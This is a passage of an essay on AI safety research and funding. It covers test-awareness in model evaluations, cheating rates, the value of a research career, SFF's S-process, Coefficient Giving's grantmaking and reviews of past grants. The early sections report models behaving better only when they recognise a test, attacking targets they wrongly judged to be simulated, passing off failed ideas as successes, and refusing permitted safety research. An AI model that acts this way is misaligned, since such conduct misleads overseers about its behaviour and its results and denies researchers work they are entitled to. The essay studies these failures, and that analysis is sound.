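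Awareness of being tested could in principle account for the whole fall in the attack rate. Suppose that a newer model attacks as often as Mythos 5, except that it never attacks when it recognises a test. If it recognises 62.5 per cent of tests, its measured attack rate falls from 80 per cent to 30, but it is no safer than Mythos 5 outside tests. The same doubt applies to OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate of cheating in the table. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews its safety documentation, which reports more signs than before that the model recognised when it was being evaluated.

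Recognising a test can also make behaviour worse. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked after concluding, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model claims to think that nothing is real. Good behaviour by a model that recognises a test is much weaker evidence, since the model may be behaving well because it is being tested.

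Records of what models have done in other settings would help. In September 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mainly from its own testing and training, for cases in which Claude had broken into other organisations' systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports four cases, all from hacking tests built by one outside partner, and none of similar severity elsewhere. This is mildly reassuring about behaviour outside such tests. But the company was examining its own models, its first search missed one of the four cases, and without a count from earlier years we can't tell whether such incidents are becoming rarer.

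### How much of the improvement is due to research?

Even if newer models do behave better, safety research may not be the reason. Customers don't want agents that delete other people's files, so developers would have worked on the problem anyway, and the July incidents gave them another reason to. More capable models may also cheat less because they can complete more tasks honestly, although AISI's results are evidence against this as a general explanation.

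A developer could measure the effect of a safety method by training two copies of a model, one with the method and one without, and comparing them on private tests. Outsiders can only compare finished models, which differ in many ways. They can't tell from comparing Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 whether a difference in behavior came from a new alignment technique or from cleaner training data.

Donors can claim credit for a still smaller share of the improvement. Suppose, using invented shares, that alignment methods account for half of the ten-point fall in cheating between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and that a fifth of their effect would have come too late for the new model without outside funding. Donors could then claim one point. Converting that point into microdooms would require an estimate of how much reducing everyday cheating lowers the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic research cited by Faisal gives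 some reason to think it does, because models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously, but nobody has measured the size of the effect.

### When AI does the research

All of these estimates assume that people do the research. AI does a growing share of it, and the Anthropic models mentioned earlier made about four times as much progress on one safety problem as two human researchers did. The effect on the value of another human researcher depends on whether AI replaces people or makes them more productive.

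If AI substitutes for human researchers, the safety workforce is effectively much larger. If AI does the work of 10,000 researchers alongside the 1,100 people in the field, an extra career averts about 1.6 microdooms on the logarithmic curve instead of 16.

If AI instead makes each person ten times as productive, the value of an extra career on the same curve doesn't change. The total effect of H people, each k times as productive as before, is proportional to ln(kH), which has a slope of 1/H whatever the value of k. The newcomer does ten times as much work, but everyone else has already done ten times as much, so each new piece of work is worth a tenth of what it was. The value of a career would rise only if returns diminished more slowly than they do on this curve.

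People may be hardest to replace at checking results. AISI warns that cheating is especially dangerous in safety research, where success is hard to verify. Suppose AI tries 1,000 ideas for making models safer, and 50 of them work. Suppose also that it passes off failed ideas as successes at one of the rates Gray Swan measured.

| Rate of cheating | False successes | Share of reported successes that are false |
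|---|---|---|
| 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 8 | 13% |
| 4.1% (Claude Opus 5.5) | 39 | 44% |
| 14.1% (Claude Opus 5) | 134 | 73% |

These rates come from ordinary tasks and might be higher or lower in research. But because good ideas are rare, even a model that rarely cheats can produce a list of discoveries of which nearly half are wrong. A newcomer who would mostly run routine experiments is competing with AI. Someone who can tell the 50 real successes from the 39 false ones is more valuable than before, at least until AI can do that reliably too. Research that lowers the rate of cheating also becomes more valuable, because it makes all later automated research more trustworthy.

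AI can help with safety research only if it doesn't refuse the work. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when used as coding assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5, frequently refused to take part in safety research. Newer models may refuse less. But if AI made capabilities researchers ten times as productive and, because of refusals, made safety researchers only five times as productive, then fixing the refusals would add as much safety research as doubling the number of safety researchers.

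## How do funders choose between interventions, and do they check their judgements afterwards?

Funders compare interventions every time they approve one budget and turn down another, whether or not they write down an estimate. A rough count from March 2026 found the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time staff investigating AI safety grants worldwide. Some funders ask several people to estimate the value of each additional dollar and use software to divide the money. Most rely on one person's judgement of one grant at a time.

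### Dividing money along curves

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses software for the grants it recommends to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Its method is the S-process, short for "Simulation Process", and it comes close to asking for leverage directly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* and accounts from people who took part in earlier rounds describe these steps:

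1. Tallinn appoints recommenders, of whom there were 12 in 2025.
2. For each applicant they assess, recommenders draw a curve for the value of each further dollar. In earlier rounds they set the value of the first dollar, the sum beyond which more money would be useless, and how the curve bends between them.
3. They discuss their disagreements and redraw their curves.
4. Tallinn draws similar curves for the recommenders, showing how much he values letting each of them direct more money.
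5. The software hands out the money in small steps, which were $1,000 in earlier rounds. At each step it picks the recommender Tallinn most wants to fund next, and gives the money to the applicant whose next dollar that recommender values most.
6. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

Suppose a recommender has $500,000 for a research lab and a policy group. (All the figures in this example are invented.) If the lab has received *a* thousand dollars and the policy group *b* thousand, the recommender values the next dollar at

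10 − a/50 for the lab and 6 − b/100 for the policy group.

The first $200,000 goes to the lab, which lowers the value of its next dollar to 6. The software then splits the rest so that the next dollar is worth the same whether it goes to the lab or the policy group. The lab ends with $300,000 and the policy group with $200,000, and a further dollar to either is worth 4.

A second recommender now joins with $300,000, thinks the lab is useless and gives everything to the policy group. The first recommender then sees less need to support the policy group and moves $100,000 from it to the lab. Each organisation ends up with $400,000. The lab's grant has risen by a third because a recommender who thinks it is useless joined.

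This happens because one enthusiast is enough to get an applicant funded. Colleagues who think a project is harmful can argue against it, but they can't outvote its supporter. This helps unusual ideas that a committee would reject, but also lets through projects that most recommenders think would raise the risk. Averaging the curves would give sceptics more weight. If the second recommender valued the policy group's next dollar at 8 − b/100, the average curves would give the lab $300,000 of the $800,000, not $400,000. SFF allocates some money this way, through a "Synthetic Mean Recommender", which accounted for $3.6 million of the $34.3 million total in 2025.

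The 2025 results show how much an applicant's funding can depend on a few people. PIBBSS, which supports research on AI alignment, got $1,002,000 from the three recommenders in one track and $12,000 from the six in another. SecureDNA, which works on screening orders for synthetic DNA, got $77,000 from the first track and $1,423,000 from the second. These gaps may overstate the disagreement, since recommenders have less reason to support an applicant that someone else is already funding.

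Applicants can also get more money under these curves by asking for more. If the policy group convinces the first recommender that it could use $1.2 million instead of $600,000, the group's curve falls half as fast. The group then gets $240,000 of the original $500,000, even though no recommender values its first dollar more highly than before.

### Judging one grant at a time

Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until 2025) is by far the largest funder of AI safety. A staff member investigates a proposal and writes up the case for it and the doubts about it. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a typical grant now needs the approval of only one other person. It approved one grant, $10 million for an institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. Its staff also look for gaps and recruit people to fill them.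 Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, has relied more on group discussion. Its *April 2019* grant report says that managers chose 21 grantees through independent votes and discussion aimed at consensus.

A funder that judges grants one at a time still has to compare them. Coefficient's staff speak of a "bar", a minimum return that each dollar must reach. In the worked example the bar was 4, which the software calculated from the curves and the budget. A grant investigator has to keep the bar in mind, and two investigators in different fields may have different bars without knowing it.

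The comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), a recruitment post by a member of Coefficient's AI staff, include a debate about the two methods. A commenter who has sometimes been an SFF recommender asked why Coefficient was so short of grantmakers when at least five established groups could each use another $10 million. The commenter pointed out that SFF's temporary recommenders move millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. Coefficient replied that a good group may be looking for other funders, may be waiting in a queue, or may have uses for the money that are worthwhile but below its bar for funding. It added that people with more time and context might have turned down some of SFF's choices. Neither side compared how the two funders' grants turned out, which would help to settle the disagreement.

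### Research or policy?

Public figures only partly show how funders divide their money between technical and policy work. In 2025 Coefficient committed $351 million to technical safety, security and building up the field, compared with $168 million in 2024. Its technical team alone made more than $150 million in grants, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest of who funds what, puts Coefficient's total for AI safety at $400 million. The $49 million difference between this total and the $351 million is not a reliable estimate of policy spending, because the $400 million comes from a public list of grants and outsiders don't know how much the list leaves out.

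SFF leans towards policy and advocacy instead. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) estimates that 86 per cent of its money went to AI, but doesn't separate research from policy. In a rough classification of SFF's recipients, 14 groups that mainly do policy or advocacy, such as MIRI and the AI Policy Institute, received about $10.4 million. Twelve groups and individuals who mainly do technical research received about $5.2 million, and the rest do both or something else. But Coefficient's technical team alone gave away more than four times SFF's whole budget. Dickens's estimate that advocacy gets less than a tenth as much as research may well be right, but these figures aren't enough to confirm it.

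### What new money does to the next dollar

Funding is growing very quickly. These are the *Bulletin*'s best guesses, in millions of dollars:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| SFF | 35 | 30 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
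| Total | 535 | 1,770 |

Some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, but total giving still roughly triples from 2025 to 2026. If returns to a year's spending are logarithmic, an extra dollar in 2026 achieves about 30 per cent of what it would have achieved in 2025. According to Coefficient's recruitment post, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years.

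Money is then less scarce than people who can spend it well. In the same post, Coefficient expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and says that without the hire the money usually waits another year. If research loses a fifth of its value with each year of delay, as the QARY model assumed, delaying $30 million by a year is as bad as losing $6 million. Coefficient says that staff time is now the main limit on its work, though it has an incentive to make a job it is advertising sound important. Lightcone Commons is trying to ease the shortage with a faster version of the S-process that runs four times a year.

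Coefficient will probably pay for an obviously good project eventually, so a donor who gives $1 million to one may only free up Coefficient's money for a project closer to its minimum standard. The donor can add more where large funders are slow, unwelcome or legally limited, as with donations to political candidates. *Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000, because they know of projects that the professional has never heard of. Coefficient argues that money organisations receive now is worth more than money they receive in two years, because they need time to hire and plan.

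Matching offers need the same scrutiny. About $9.7 million of SFF's 2025 recommendations depended on gifts from other donors. When SFF matches a gift dollar for dollar, the organisation gets two dollars for each one the donor gives. But Tallinn might otherwise have spent the second dollar on something nearly as good, in which case the match adds little to the gift's impact.

### Do people's valuations agree?

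All of these methods depend on someone's judgement of how much more valuable one thing is than another. Nuño Sempere, who made the cost-per-basis-point estimate for safety research described earlier, tested the reliability of such judgements in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (2022). He asked six researchers to compare 15 pieces of writing, ranging from a comment on an internet forum to the paper that founded information theory. An app showed them two works at a time and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other.

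The researchers put the works in broadly similar orders but disagreed enormously about how much more valuable one work was than another. One researcher judged the most valuable work to be worth about 100,000 times as much as the least valuable, while another put the ratio at about four trillion. They also contradicted themselves. One researcher's answers to three successive comparisons implied that one work was worth 2 × 100 × 2 = 400 times as much as another, but the same researcher said 33 when asked to compare the two directly.

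That is a twelvefold inconsistency, and it would affect how the S-process divides money. If the first recommender in the worked example valued the lab's dollars twelve times as highly, the lab would get $476,000 of the $500,000 and the policy group $24,000. The participants spent only an hour or two on the whole exercise, while SFF's recommenders spend much longer and argue with one another. But the recommenders also have dozens of applicants to assess.

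A second experiment, described in Sempere's *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), was closer to real grantmaking. Six people retrospectively estimated the value of nine grants. Most of them first used two methods, one based on pairs of grants and one that compared each grant with a standard unit, such as a year of Paul Christiano's work. In many cases, the same person's two 90 per cent ranges for the same grant did not overlap. After an hour's discussion, the group's estimates mostly overlapped. This is mildly encouraging, but the participants may have deferred to whoever seemed to know most, and one person's range for the top grant was so wide (0.1 to 1,000) that it would overlap with almost any other estimate.

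Several participants thought that one grant was worth most of the total. It had gone to research at Oxford on the global politics of AI, the work that became GovAI. Sempere tried estimating GovAI's effect step by step:

- a 12 per cent chance of human-level AI before 2030;
- a 30 per cent chance that it would be built in Britain;
- a 90 per cent chance that DeepMind would then be the builder;
- an improvement of 5 percentage points in the chance of its going well.

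Multiplying these numbers gives 0.16 percentage points of risk, or about 1,600 microdooms. Sempere's answer was 0.081 points, apparently because he also multiplied by the 50 per cent chance he had started from. He then replaced the single numbers with ranges and reported 0.52 points, but those ranges have a mean of only about 0.05. Readers can find these mistakes because he wrote out the steps instead of just stating that GovAI was the best grant. This is why he recommends explicit estimates for important decisions.

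### Did the grants work?

A review of past grants could test whether a project delivered what it promised, whether an intermediate outcome followed, or whether the risk of catastrophe fell. Most reviews so far have tested delivery.

The largest check covers Open Philanthropy's forecasts. Its staff can add predictions to the write-up of a grant, such as a 70 per cent chance that the grantee will have staff in two more European countries by a certain date. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports 2,850 of these across all the causes the organisation funded. By March 2022, 1,345 had come due, and staff had marked 743 of them true or false.

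The review used the Brier score, which is the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70 per cent forecast scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't. Open Philanthropy's staff averaged 0.217, compared with the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50 per cent. Events happened about as often as staff expected, except that only a little over half of the eight predictions made with more than 90 per cent confidence came true. But staff were not very good at telling which events would happen. Prieto reports a colleague's explanation that this takes research, and that staff produced most forecasts in seconds or minutes.

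Open Philanthropy's staff usually scored their own predictions, and they had yet to score more than a third of those that were due. Some predictions concerned intermediate outcomes, such as new promises by companies to stop using eggs from caged hens. Others were about Open Philanthropy itself, for instance that it would want to renew the grant. Even a perfect score would not show that the grants had made a difference, because a group that hired three analysts, as predicted, might have hired just as many without the money.

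GiveWell (2024), which mainly recommends global health charities, reviewed its forecasts and found them slightly too optimistic. It also found that it had sometimes made forecasts about its future analyses but not finished the analyses by the time the forecasts came due.

For AI safety, *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) looked at 23 grants worth $803,650, at least two years after the fund made them.

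| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Of the 23 grants, 11 (48 per cent) did at least as well as expected. If all six of the unknown grants had succeeded, the figure would be 74 per cent. Sempere mostly relied on short internet searches, left out five grants because of conflicts of interest, and judged success against his own idea of what was expected. He counted as a success a grant for Robert Miles's videos about AI alignment, whose average audience rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, but said it was still uncertain whether the videos had produced any researchers or donors.

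*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026) examined 17 programmes that train people to work in AI safety. Funders have spent at least $70 million on them in total, but none had published results for a comparison group, such as rejected applicants. Those that considered what would have happened without the programme relied on asking their participants. The fellowship MATS reports that more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, but it accepts only 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and people that strong might often have found such work anyway.

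A programme could run a better test without much difficulty by taking 200 applicants close to its admission line and admitting 100 of them at random. If 80 of those admitted and 60 of those rejected were doing safety work two years later, the programme could fairly claim to have added about 20 people, since chance would very rarely produce such a gap.

*Using forecasts to inform donation decisions* (2026) goes further than most towards measuring intermediate outcomes. It compares AI safety projects by forecasting whether, by 31 December 2028, a named outsider will take a publicly documented action that requires commitment and relies on the project's new work. For the campaign group ControlAI, the action is a sitting parliamentarian signing its statement. For Transluce, which makes tools for examining AI systems, it is a leading developer or a government institute recording that it used them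 in an official evaluation. Citations and social media attention don't count.

The forecasts behind the study depend heavily on the wording of their questions. In FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts*, the Transluce question requires two separate organisations to name Transluce's tools in public. According to the forecast, many developers and institutes already use the tools privately, and the obstacle is getting them to say so. Transluce could therefore fail the test even if its work made AI safer. The question also fits some projects badly, including shared workspaces and awareness campaigns.

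| Check | Delivery | Intermediate outcome | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's forecasts | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Sempere's review of grantees | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Training programmes' own surveys | Yes | By self-report | No |
| Outside actions by the end of 2028 | No | Yes, once due | No |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund uses a different kind of incentive. It gives some people, whom it calls speculators, budgets for quick grants between rounds. It later adjusts those budgets by settling what it calls "impact futures", so a speculator's earlier choices affect how much they can give in future.

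### What a testable judgement would look like

To test its judgements of leverage, a funder would have to estimate what the next dollar adds in a way that events could prove wrong. SFF's curves are judgements about the next dollar, but no event could show that a value of 10 was wrong, because only the ratios between values affect the result. Coefficient's forecasts can turn out wrong, but they don't cover what the next dollar adds.

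Suppose that in January 2027 a donor considers giving $1 million to a group that builds a tool for monitoring AI agents. A workable record would need four entries, all written before the donor pays (the figures are invented):

- A dated forecast of an observable outcome. With the grant, there is a 30 per cent chance that by 31 December 2028 at least two leading developers will have published a safety report that describes using the tool to decide whether to release a model.
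- The counterfactual. Without the grant the chance is 20 per cent, because another funder would probably pay for part of the work.
- The link to risk. If the outcome happens, it lowers the probability of AI catastrophe by 100 microdooms.
- A review. A named person who had no part in the decision will score the forecast by 31 March 2029.

The estimated leverage is (0.30 − 0.20) × 100 = 10 microdooms per $1 million. Neyman's estimate for donations to Bores included most of these parts, but Neyman didn't set a date for judging what Bores would achieve in Congress.

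GiveWell's experience suggests scheduling the review for when the evidence will exist and making sure someone has time to collect it. The donor should also record what would prompt an earlier review, such as AI reaching a capability years ahead of forecast, as it did on the virology test. For work that comes in stages, the Federation of American Scientists suggests multiplying the probability of each milestone by the value it adds to the earlier ones, then summing the results. If a working tool is worth 1 unit and has an 80 per cent chance, and its adoption would add 4 units and has a 30 per cent chance, the project's expected value is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 units. The donor can then learn from the first milestone without waiting for the second.

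A funder can learn almost nothing from one record, but could learn more from a hundred. If it made 100 such grants and its forecasts were right, about 30 of the outcomes would happen. If the grants made no difference and the 20 per cent baseline was right, about 20 would. Chance would usually move either figure by only four or five. But there would also be about 30 successes if the grants did nothing and the true baseline was 30 per cent.

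To separate these explanations, the funder has to make the same forecasts for applicants it doesn't fund. The most useful applicants to include would be those it turns away for lack of staff time rather than merit, because they should resemble the grantees most closely. Coefficient has a queue of such proposals. If 30 per cent of the funded projects reach their outcome and 20 per cent of the comparable unfunded ones do, the difference supports the 10-point effect.

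The estimate of 100 microdooms would still be a judgement. A reviewer could only check whether the reasons for it still held, for example whether the developers had acted on what the tool found.

Keeping such records would take little time. Sempere's second experiment took between 2.6 and 4.9 hours of work per grant, including the time of all six participants. At 4.9 hours each, the 226 AI safety grants that Coefficient listed for 2025, worth $400 million in total, would take about 1,100 hours, a little over half of one person's working year.
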